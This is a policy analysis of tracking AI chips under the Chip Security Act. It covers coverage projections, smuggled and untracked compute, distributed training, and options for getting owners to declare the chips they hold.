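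A smuggler could still buy new servers from an owner in the United States and take them out of the country undeclared, and nobody would have added a location check to their chips. The bill would also let the Commerce Department record the location and end user of every exported chip, but Rehman notes that it wouldn't require this, so investigators might have no record to check a chip's location against.

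A broader mandate could cover every new chip from a US designer, including those sold in the US. It would mainly miss Huawei's chips, which make up a larger share of devices than of computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, which makes Huawei's share about a fifth of the two companies' total. But Huawei's chips are much weaker, so their capacity will total only 880,000 H100e, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's.

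If all designers deliver about 33 million H100e in 2026, as the growth rate implies, Huawei's share is a little under 3%. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips in China, but they compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory. A mandate on all US designers would therefore have a *c* of perhaps 95–97%.

Huawei's share will probably not grow much before 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) projected that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even under very aggressive assumptions about its production. Epoch AI reaches a similar result by estimating how much high-bandwidth memory Huawei can get. This is the fast memory packaged with the processor in most AI chips, and China makes little of it. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before US controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch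 AI expects that supply to run out in 2026.

Huawei's output would be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028 if it used only Chinese-made memory. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied, which Epoch AI considers implausible, the figure would be about 11%. Measured by memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model, Huawei's 2028 output using Chinese-made memory would be 3.2% of Nvidia's.

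These small percentages understate the problem for a policy aimed at China, where Huawei's chips are concentrated. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through 2025, and Huawei's estimated output for 2026 alone is larger. A US tracking rule can't make Huawei add a location check for American officials, so even a rule that covered every US-designed chip would miss Huawei's.

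A mandate would probably also leave out gaming cards. Aarne and Petrie think the best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than data center chips, and are arguably better value. They still think an international agreement could exempt these cards, for two reasons. Large companies avoid using them for legal and practical reasons, and intelligence agencies or inspectors would probably notice anyone gathering enough for a large cluster.

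### If growth slows

Coverage rises quickly only because the industry keeps making far more chips each year than the year before. Shortages of chips, electricity or money could slow this rise in coverage.

Electricity for data centers was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025, according to CNAS, but by 2026 the tightest limit was chip production. TSMC and the memory makers had invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, and a new TSMC plant takes two to four years to build. TSMC's chief executive did not expect supply to catch up with demand before 2027. The chief executive of SK Hynix, a memory maker, said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

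Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia accounts for the memory shortage by projecting Nvidia's output from the expected supply of high-bandwidth memory and Nvidia's share of it. It projects that output will roughly double each year, from 23 million H100e in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028.

If other designers grew at the same pace, the world's stock would rise from about 53 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 122 million a year later and 266 million the year after. A worldwide mandate that began at the end of 2026 would cover 57% of capacity after one year and 80% after two. The memory shortage would reduce coverage by only three or four percentage points compared with 2.5-fold annual growth.

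Money could be a tighter limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by the five largest cloud companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would need loans, new investors or savings to keep expanding. AI capital spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks accelerating computing production further would require dramatic changes in the economy. A return to 3.3-fold growth therefore looks unlikely.

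A much harsher test is to suppose that output stops growing on the cut-off date. After several years of 2.5-fold growth, the chips delivered in the past year make up 60% of the stock. If designers kept delivering that amount every year and no chips failed, worldwide coverage after *t* years would be:

0.6*t* / (1 + 0.6*t*)

That gives 38% after one year, 55% after two and 64% after three. If computing output instead fell by half and stayed there, coverage would be 23%, 38% and 47%. Better chips make such a fall less likely, since each dollar buys more capacity.

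A shortage of electricity would encourage operators to replace old chips with more efficient ones. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell. Replacing old chips would quickly raise coverage at an operator's own site, but those chips would still be untracked wherever they went next.

When chips are scarce, owners instead keep their old ones longer. CNAS reports that Meta extended the planned life of some older data centers because it couldn't buy new servers quickly enough. Shortages therefore reduce the supply of tracked chips and also keep untracked ones in use.

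Retrofits add the most coverage when chip output grows slowly. Updating half the old stock would add 18 percentage points to coverage after three years if output stopped growing, but three points at 2.5-fold growth. A government that relies on new production to raise coverage depends on the chip industry continuing to expand, and retrofits reduce that dependence.

### How published projections compare

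Two published projections concern mechanisms built into new chips, which would take longer to introduce than a location check. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) uses Epoch AI's data on Nvidia to estimate that an older generation remains useful for developing the most advanced AI for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation launches. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the coverage formula gives coverage of 92% after 2.7 years and 97% after 3.9, so the two calculations agree fairly well on how quickly new chips displace old ones.

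Estimates differ on when to start counting. Petrie and Aarne add one to four years for designers to build the mechanism into all leading chips, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They also expect displacement to take longer if growth slows, and doubt that the current trend can continue past 2030 because AI would begin to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an even longer estimate for hardware that counts the operations a chip performs. Leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and it would take another four years for enough chips to have it, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

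If a mandate accepts location checks through firmware, most of the difference disappears, because Nvidia's current chips already contain the keys those checks need. Inspections need no new hardware either. The longer estimates better fit a mandate for tamper-proof chips. Coverage under that mandate would also grow more slowly at first than the formula assumes, because companies would keep selling older designs while production of the new ones increased.

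### The cost of delay

The untracked stock grows by a factor of *g* for each year between the law's passage and the cut-off date. A one-year delay makes it 2.5 times as large at the recent growth rate, and more than triples it at 3.3-fold annual growth.

Suppose the Chip Security Act became law in December 2026, when the world's stock was about 53 million H100e, and capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year. The stock would reach about 83 million H100e by the original bill's 180-day deadline and 133 million by the later one-year deadline. If Commerce took all the time allowed, the longer deadline would add about 50 million H100e to the stock sold before tracking was required, which is more than the world's total stock at the end of September 2026.

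About three-quarters of those chips would probably stay in the United States. But over the whole year, designers would send about 20 million H100e abroad without any new security requirement, as much as the entire world's stock at the end of 2025. If growth were twofold instead, about 13 million would go abroad.

Each week of delay matters more than the last because production keeps rising. At 2.5-fold growth, designers would be delivering about 2.3 million H100e a week by December 2027, more than three times Epoch AI's median estimate of the total capacity smuggled into China through 2025.

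Stronger mechanisms could take much longer. Rehman points out that the March 2026 version of the bill gives Commerce two years to assess them and up to two more to require them, although Commerce no longer has to require any. If it does, the requirement could begin as late as about four years after enactment. By then, if capacity grows 2-fold to 2.5-fold a year, chips sold in the meantime would make up 94–97% of the world's capacity. Those chips would have only the basic mechanism, except for some in the United States that would have none, so the new requirement would initially cover almost no capacity.

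The bill also extends the deadline for a rule on reporting failed checks and evidence of tampering, from 180 days to a year. Rehman wants Commerce to act well before these deadlines.

Petrie and Aarne wanted their proposed mechanism ready for large-scale use by 2027 because they expect companies to build huge data centers between 2025 and 2030. They think AI development after 2030 may take place on the same hardware.

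Delaying a mandate would lower the percentage of compute covered only temporarily. If the mandate were worldwide and compute grew 2.5-fold a year, a December 2026 cut-off would give 94% coverage by December 2029, compared with 84% for a December 2027 cut-off. By December 2031, coverage would be 99% and 97%. But the later cut-off would leave 2.5 times as many H100e in chips sold before the cut-off, and most of those chips would still work.

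### A smaller share of the same amount

Coverage rises mainly because new chips add to the total, while most of the older chips remain. If the cut-off were December 2027, the older stock would be 133 million H100e. Two years later, it would provide only 16% of the world's capacity, but about 131 million H100e would still be working if chips failed at the rate measured on the Delta supercomputer. Even if a quarter had gone out of service, about 100 million would remain, five times the world's stock at the end of 2025.

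A regulator could therefore report rapid progress in coverage without finding any old chips. Similarly, the smuggled chips in China, estimated at 660,000 H100e, were about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 and would be less than 0.1% by the end of 2029, but their holders could still run the same programs on them.

If a mandate covered only exports, the amount of untracked compute would grow. New chips in the United States and new Chinese-made chips would raise it from 133 million H100e to about 650 million in two years. Most of that growth would be in the data centers of large American companies, which know where their chips are. The old chips abroad would be a smaller but harder problem. They would make up 28% of the old stock, or about 37 million H100e.

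## What AI work could be done on chips that stay untracked?

If someone gathered 10,000 untracked H100s in one well-run data center, the chips would need about two months to do as much computing as GPT-4's training used. They would need about 20 years to match the largest training runs that companies were probably doing in mid-2026. The same chips could run about 300 copies of Kimi K3, a leading model that anyone could download that year, and the copies could be in different buildings. A stock of this size therefore matters more for using AI than for developing the most advanced models.

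### From chips to training runs

Analysts measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes:

operations = chips × operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It is often about 40%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. For 100,000 H100s, the result is:

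100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶

The table repeats this for smaller stocks. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) provides the estimates for Llama 3.1 and for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024. The study is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors strict limits on AI development.

| H100s | Operations in 100 days | Closest known training run |
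|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10²⁴) |
| 10,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10²⁵) |
| 100,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) |

H100s are up to twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so a developer who could train that way might double these totals.

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run as of mid-2026 was still the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Companies rarely disclose how much computing they used to train newer models, so larger runs have probably taken place. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations by mid-2026. That size is plausible, because Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could supply about that much computing in 100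 days.

The best models don't always come from the largest training runs. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, less than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more of its effort into further training of a smaller model. By the formula, 10,000 H100s could do that much computing in a little over six months.

A holder with few chips can train for longer, but only up to a point. If a run takes too long, a competitor who starts later with better methods and hardware will finish with a better model. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth starting:

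*T* = 1 / (*g*ₕ + *g*ₛ + *g*ᵢ)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates (as natural logarithms) of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending. At recent rates, *T* is about 4.5 months. Someone who has old chips and can't buy more gains nothing from waiting for better hardware or a bigger budget, so only the software term applies. If software efficiency triples each year, *T* becomes 1 / ln 3 years, or about 11 months. In that time 10,000 H100s could perform 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, less than a quarter of Grok 4's total.

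Developers also need computing power for more than the final training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments. At the end of 2025, the five leading US developers each had between 0.6 million and 1.7 million H100e for research, training and serving customers. A developer that copies published methods can skip many of the experiments but would still need some extra computing power to allow for mistakes.

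### What separates a pile of chips from a cluster

The 40% utilization in the formula assumes a purpose-built cluster. In ordinary training, the chips process a batch of data, combine the corrections each has calculated for the model, and apply them before starting the next batch, so every chip has to wait for the slowest one.

This takes very fast connections. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agora* that chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and servers in the same cluster exchange tens. A home internet connection uploads less than 0.01 gigabytes per second. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in the usual way over such connections would take about 5,000 years, because each of about 235,000 updates would take eight days to send.

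Power and cooling limit where a cluster can go. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that a working H100 draws about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server, and adds 60% for cooling. A thousand H100s would need about 1.6 megawatts (MW), 10,000 about 16 MW, and 100,000 about 160 MW. A 20,000-chip site would use as much electricity as 26,000 American homes and take up at least 5,000 square meters.

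The cluster also needs engineers who can keep it running. At the rate of unplanned interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run, a 10,000-chip cluster would stop about five times a day, and the engineers would have to find the fault and restart the work each time. Far fewer companies have this experience than have the chips.

How hard it is to hide a cluster depends on who is looking. Parshall notes that satellites readily detect facilities above about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 6,000 H100s. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough power to disguise a 32 MW cluster as part of their normal load, and most are heavily documented plants such as refineries and steel mills. Parshall assumes that the government wants to find the cluster and can read the electricity meters. A Chinese company with smuggled chips may not face such a government. It could put the chips in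 an ordinary commercial data center and conceal only which chips it was using and how it got them.

Because of these obstacles, the total number of untracked chips is a poor guide to how large a training run they could support. In a single cluster, the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates smugglers took into China could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, close to the likely size of the largest 2026 runs. But the chips went to many separate buyers.

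### Training across separate sites

Researchers have found ways to train one model across several sites with much less communication between them. In the best-known method, DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 100 steps before combining its changes with the other sites' changes. Developers can also compress the data that sites send. Another approach splits the model so that each site holds only some of its layers.

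*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest run of this kind over the public internet. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200s, trained a model with 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The chips alternated between computing for 20 minutes and exchanging data for 70 seconds, so they spent about 94.5% of the time computing. In INTELLECT-1, a smaller run from 2024, the figure was 82%.

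Avraham and colleagues used much weaker hardware. Over 40 days, they trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 330 contributor machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, while owners joined and left throughout. A Google team tested a version of DiLoCo in which groups of chips don't wait for each other (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*).

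| Run | Parameters | Hardware | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 sites with eight H100s each | Chips computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 sites with at least eight B200s each | Chips computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (Avraham and colleagues) | 8.6 billion | 330 machines, mostly with consumer cards | 63% of a central H100 cluster's output per unit of computing |
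| Google's experiments | Up to 9 billion | Eight separate groups of TPUs | Model quality matched ordinary training |

The Google method also tolerates old and unreliable hardware. The team combined two TPU models in one run, even though the slowest groups were 18% behind the fastest. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, training in eight separate groups spent 88% of the time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related run that trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and matched the quality of single-site training.

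All of these models are small by current standards. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, which 1,000 H100s in one cluster could perform in two weeks. That is about a thousandth of the total for Grok 4. On standard tests, Covenant-72B did about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023.

Even when chips stay busy, a model may also learn less from each operation, because the sites' copies drift apart between exchanges and combining them loses some of the benefit of training. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found that with eight sites on slow connections, exchanging data a tenth as often raised chip use from 36% to 85% but made the model worse.

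The loss grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one site to eight lowers model quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 100 sites would need about 2.5 times as much compute as one cluster to reach the same quality, and 10,000 sites about 6 times. Rahman's model implies a higher factor, nearly 4 at about 100 sites. Google's results suggest a smaller loss than Epoch AI's figure at eight sites, at least for models of up to 9 billion parameters.

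Nobody has tested these estimates near frontier scale. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extended them to thousands of sites. Parshall, using a modified version of Rahman's simulator and assuming faster connections, estimates that about 130 sites of 16 H100s each could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in two years. Rahman's figure for a run of that size is more than 30 times higher. Because the estimates differ so much, it would be unwise to assume either that small sites are harmless or that someone could easily train a frontier model on them.

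Epoch AI thinks that training over the internet is technically feasible at frontier scale, but that the groups trying it are unlikely to acquire enough chips this decade. These groups' largest runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, from a tiny base. But a company or government that already has thousands of untracked chips in several buildings lacks only the fast links between them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could together do a large training run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centers.

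Spreading a run over many sites is inefficient, so a developer who does it needs more chips in total. A registry that covers most chips therefore makes this kind of evasion much harder, as Rahman argues.

Reinforcement learning suits scattered chips especially well. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems and developers then adjust it to favor the attempts that succeeded. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which separate machines can make with little communication. INTELLECT-2, which improved an existing 32-billion-parameter model this way, used about four times as much computing for the attempts as for the adjustments. Someone with untracked chips could download a strong model and train it further for a particular purpose, which takes far less computing than building one from scratch.

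### Running a model that someone else trained

A developer can release a trained model's parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. The user then needs only enough chips to hold the weights in memory and run them. *Kimi K3*, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word.

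Kimi K3's weights take up 1,561 gigabytes, according to *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from Spheron, which rents out chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 20 of them could just hold the weights. Running the model takes extra memory for each user's text, and H100s normally come in servers of eight. Spheron lists four servers, or 32 H100s, as a working setup. Yotta Labs (2026), another cloud company, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. Newer chips have more memory, and *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a program for running models, calls eight of Nvidia's B300s or AMD's MI355Xs the easiest option.

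| H100s | Copies at 32 chips each | Copies at 64 chips each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 312 | 156 |
| 100,000 | 3,125 | 1,562 |

Each copy can work on many tasks at once. Producing a token takes about two operations for each active parameter, or 208 billion in total. If we assume for illustration that a 32-chip copy runs at 5% of its chips' peak speed, it would produce about 7,600 tokens per second, enough for 380 simultaneous tasks at 20 tokens per second each. At that rate, 1,000 H100s could handle nearly 12,000 tasks at once. The roughly 2,400 H100s smuggled through a Malaysian shell company could run 75 copies, but they would need about 15 months to match the computing used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

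A small stock of chips is more useful for running models than for training them, because the work of running them divides easily. Thirty-two chips are enough to run a complete copy of the model, while a developer with 1% of the chips needed for a training run may never finish a competitive one. The copies don't have to communicate, so their owner can keep them in separate cities. Moonshot has already paid to train the model, and when a better open model comes out, the owner can install it on the same chips.

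Memory will eventually limit what old chips can run. Kimi K3 is already too large for a single H100 server, and future models may need so many old chips that running them becomes slow and expensive. But smaller models are improving too, so the owner could switch to one that fits.

Most people who want to use Kimi K3 don't need untracked chips. Willison (2026) found seven companies offering it through the online marketplace OpenRouter, most at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Spheron was renting 32 H100s for $70.40 an hour in November 2026, or about $51,000 a month. Untracked chips are valuable mainly to someone who can't rent legally, or who doesn't want a provider to be able to see or stop the work. Chinese companies have had more reason to want them since the United States began requiring licenses for large-scale remote access.

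### A moving frontier and better algorithms

A fixed stock of chips falls further behind the largest training runs every year. If those runs keep growing 5-fold a year, a stock that could supply 10% of the computing for the largest run in 2026 could supply 2% in 2027 and 0.4% in 2028. Growth could slow, however. About a third of the growth since 2018 came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI thinks that trend could end after 2027.

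At the same time, better algorithms and data reduce the computing needed to reach any given level of ability. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely:

- **About 3-fold a year.** This older estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and only the main phase of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates between roughly 3-fold and 4-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold.
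- **About 6-fold a year.** *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reached this figure by comparing models' test results with the computing used to train them. Its range runs from no improvement to 50-fold.
- **16-fold to 60-fold a year.** MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the most efficient models released from 2023 to 2025 and included the later phases of training.

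The highest figures measure how quickly followers catch up, and followers have advantages that pioneers lack, such as being able to train their models on a stronger model's answers. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought MIRI's estimate was too high but 3-fold was too low. About 6-fold is a reasonable middle value, though the evidence is weak.

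Small developers may benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many improvements help most at large scale. For runs of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of progress might have reduced the computing needed by a factor of 20, compared with a published estimate of 22,000 for much larger runs. Even 1,000 H100s can do hundreds of millions of times more computing than such a small run requires, so developers using the stocks considered here probably lose much less of the benefit.

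### When old chips could train a 2026 model

If the computing needed for a model falls by a factor of *a* each year, a fixed stock can train it after:

years = ln(computing needed now / computing available) / ln(*a*)

The largest training runs in mid-2026 likely needed 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. In 100 days, 10,000 H100s can supply 3.4 × 10²⁵, which is 73 times too few. If the operations needed to train an equally capable model fall 6-fold each year, those chips could train one after ln 73 / ln 6, or 2.4 years. The table gives the wait for each stock of chips and the year it would end.

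| H100s, used for 100 days | 3-fold progress | 6-fold progress | 16-fold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.8 years (2028) | 1.1 years (2027) | 0.7 years (2027) |
| 10,000 | 3.9 years (2030) | 2.4 years (2028) | 1.5 years (2028) |
| 1,000 | 6.0 years (2032) | 3.7 years (2030) | 2.4 years (2028) |

Most H100s should still work by then. The dates assume that each stock is in one cluster and that its owner learns the new methods, which AI companies increasingly keep secret. Spreading the chips over 100 sites would delay the dates by about six months at 6-fold progress, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the efficiency loss.

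Companies at the frontier gain from both better algorithms and 5-fold yearly growth in computing, while the owner of a fixed stock of old chips gains only from the algorithms. The old chips can therefore train better models every year, but those models fall further behind the frontier. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, the best model the old chips can train improves each year by about as much as the frontier improves in five months (ln 3 / ln 15 of a year). If algorithms improve 6-fold a year, the yearly improvement equals a little over six months of frontier progress.

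### Does the old stock become less important or more dangerous?

People who expect the old, untracked chips to become less important judge them against the frontier of AI development. Petrie and Aarne, for example, estimate how long a chip generation stays useful for the most advanced development. Epoch AI makes the same comparison when it doubts that internet-based projects will catch up with the largest companies.

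Others ask what AI developers will be able to do with a fixed amount of computing. Scher and Thiergart list progress in algorithms and distributed training among the main difficulties in verifying any agreement on AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that within a decade governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training runs if distributed training keeps improving.

The two groups mostly disagree about whether a model's danger depends on its lead over other models or on what it can do. If the aim is to preserve an American lead, a Chinese developer confined to old H100s becomes less of a concern each year. If the worry is a model that can help someone build a biological weapon, that model is just as dangerous when better ones exist, unless the better ones also improve defenses. A stock of chips too small to train such a model in 2026 might be large enough in 2029.

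The second argument is right about capability, but it overstates the role of old chips. With 6-fold progress each year, training the 2.5 × 10²⁷-operation model would take about 730,000 H100s running for 100 days in mid-2026, but only about 3,400 in 2029 and 560 in 2030. By then a developer could probably rent or buy that many chips legally, and might be able to download an equally capable model instead of training one. Tracking old chips would do most to prevent dangerous training in the next few years, while the number of chips required is still large.

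## How could owners be brought to declare the chips they hold?

A compulsory declaration with a deadline could probably cover about four-fifths of the world's AI computing capacity, because seven American companies own 78% of it and already keep lists of their chips. Smaller owners would need a stronger reason to declare, such as access to new chips. Most holders of smuggled chips would not declare them unless a government offered terms generous enough to reward smuggling.

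A declaration is a signed list of the chips an owner holds, with their serial numbers and locations. Inspectors can use it to know what to look for, and an owner who lies will have a false statement on file. A declaration alone doesn't make the chips tracked, because nobody has checked it yet.

### Five ways to treat chips people already own

| Design | Who must act | What they declare | What the government forgives | Penalty | Whom it would bring in |
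|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Nobody | Nothing | The lack of tracking, permanently | None | Nobody |
| Registration at the next sale or move | The seller or shipper | Serial numbers, buyer and new location | The lack of registration until then | Fines or a blocked sale | Owners who sell openly |
| Compulsory declaration by a deadline | Every owner above a set size | Serial numbers, owner and location | Nothing, since holding the chips was legal | Fines, or no new chips | Large companies and others that keep buying |
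| Amnesty | Late owners and holders of diverted chips | The same, plus how they got the chips | Lateness, and some or all past violations | The full penalty once the amnesty ends | Mostly people who didn't know their chips were diverted |
| Buyback or exchange | Owners who want the money or new chips | The chips they hand over | Possibly unlawful possession | None, unless a ban follows | Mostly owners of older chips |

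Full exemption is close to what the United States has now, and the Chip Security Act would continue it for old chips that stay in place. It costs nothing to run and doesn't change the terms of a sale afterward. But it would make old chips more attractive to anyone who wants to avoid tracking.

Requiring registration only when a chip is next sold or moved puts no burden on owners who keep their chips where they are. The closest published proposal is Grunewald and Fist's, under which sellers would notify BIS of foreign transfers of more than 100 chips. *Report evaluating an AI chip registration policy* notes that the US government already makes organizations report transfers of some defense articles and military technology.

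This design's main weakness is that it works slowly. If owners sold 15% of the unregistered chips each year, only 39% would be registered after three years (1 − 0.85³). Owners could also rent their chips out instead of selling them, or split a large sale into lots of 100.

Compulsory declaration has attracted more proposals. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments verifying an international agreement should first locate the chips, either by requiring owners to report them and backing the reports with inspections or by monitoring chip factories, and then monitor the chips themselves. They list tracking existing chips among the tasks that must start early. *OHGOOD*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would have an international nonprofit keep a register of AI chips and their owners. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a plan by Ramiah and colleagues that combines chip registries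 with hardware limits on how much computing a chip can do.

The OHGOOD register would record a unique identifier for each new chip when it is made. The chip registration report estimates that the US government would have to work with only two or three companies, including Nvidia and AMD, to enforce registration at that stage. Manufacturers could also help with old chips. Nvidia may not know who owns every H100 it has sold, but it can list their serial numbers, and the register would then show which ones nobody had claimed.

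A size threshold would exempt owners with a single server from declaring, but evaders could split up their chips to stay under it. If the threshold were 1,000 chips, someone could put 900 in each of ten shell companies. The rule would therefore have to add up the holdings of companies under common control.

Nobody appears to have published a detailed amnesty or buyback plan for AI chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 466,000 chips were smuggled into China. Buying them all back at about $17,000 each, the price of a used H100, would cost about $7.9 billion, and many of them are Blackwells, which cost more. By comparison, the Trump administration requested $450 million for all of BIS's work in fiscal year 2027, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

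Nvidia could offer tracked B200s in exchange for untracked H100s, then reinstall the H100s in a data center it trusts. This could cost less than buying the H100s back. A $37,000 B200 has the capacity of 2.5 H100s, so replacing one H100 with equivalent new capacity costs about $14,800, slightly less than the old chip might sell for. The exchange could work in Malaysia or Brazil, but in China it would give smugglers better chips than the ones they had.

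### What approved data centers already report

BIS already requires declarations from a small group of foreign data centers. Under its validated end-user program, it approves a data center in advance, and exporters can then ship chips there without applying for a license each time. BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* sets out what the operator must report twice a year, by January 15 and July 15:

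- its current inventory of the items it has received under the program;
- when each item arrived and who received it;
- how it is using its computing capacity;
- who its customers are and what they use the capacity for.

BIS can ask to review the records and visit the site. According to the June 2026 text on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes trade regulations, applicants must agree to visits by US officials before they are approved. An approved data center may transfer its chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites.

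The operator gets faster deliveries in return, so the program is a useful model for chips that are already installed. BIS could offer the same terms to any foreign data center that declared all its chips, including those it bought before applying. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could also extend its recordkeeping rules to require inventory records from companies outside the program.

The reports would need more detail to support a registry. The regulation requires a "record of current inventory" but doesn't mention serial numbers, so two sites could count the same server if it moved between their reporting dates. The reporting duty can also lapse, because the program's conditions no longer apply to a type of chip if BIS stops requiring a license for it, though BIS can still review the old shipping records.

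### What happens to owners who confess

Owners who have broken export rules can already report themselves to BIS. *Part 764*, the enforcement section of the export regulations, treats voluntary disclosure as a reason to reduce the penalty. If a company finds a significant violation and deliberately doesn't report it, BIS treats that as a reason to increase the penalty.

For a serious violation, the process works as follows:

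1. The company notifies BIS as soon as possible after discovering the violation, with its senior management's approval.
2. It reviews its past exports, ideally over the previous five years.
3. Within 180 days, it sends a full account of what happened, who was involved and which items they shipped.
4. BIS investigates, then closes the case, sends a warning, seeks a penalty or refers the matter to the Justice Department.

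Minor mistakes need only a short report, and BIS normally waives the five-year review for them.

Disclosing a violation can greatly reduce the penalty. US law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction. Under BIS's guidelines, disclosure lowers the starting point for calculating the penalty in the worst cases to no more than half that maximum. For $30 million worth of H100s, the starting point could fall from $60 million to $30 million.

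A smuggler has good reasons to hesitate, though. Disclosure doesn't prevent criminal prosecution, and an individual who willfully broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison. The senior managers who must approve the disclosure may be the people at risk. A disclosure also counts only if it reaches BIS before any US agency has learned much the same facts from another source and begun an inquiry.

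Checking serial numbers could turn an owner who had no part in the smuggling into a violator, because someone who learns that a chip was diverted can't lawfully keep using it. The regulations let anyone report the violation and ask BIS for permission to continue using the chip, but permission doesn't excuse earlier violations. Returning the chip to the United States requires only a notice to BIS.

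Asking permission case by case would be slow if a compulsory declaration exposed thousands of diverted chips at once. BIS once wrote a general rule for a similar problem. When the United States ended its comprehensive embargo on Libya in April 2004, some American goods there had arrived illegally. BIS called them the "installed base" and divided them into two groups:

- **Less sensitive goods.** People could use and service them without a license if they sent BIS a report within 90 days, including everything they knew about how the goods had reached Libya.
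- **More sensitive goods.** People had to apply for a license first. BIS looked favorably on civilian uses and generally refused military, police and intelligence ones.

Anyone who had taken part in the original illegal export could not use these terms and had to go through the ordinary disclosure process. BIS therefore forgave later holders in exchange for information about the smugglers.

Advanced AI chips would probably fall into the stricter group, but the same approach could work for chips in countries where BIS would now license them. It fits chips in China less well. Letting people keep old equipment in Libya didn't undermine the embargo because the embargo had already ended, but the United States still restricts exports of advanced chips to China.

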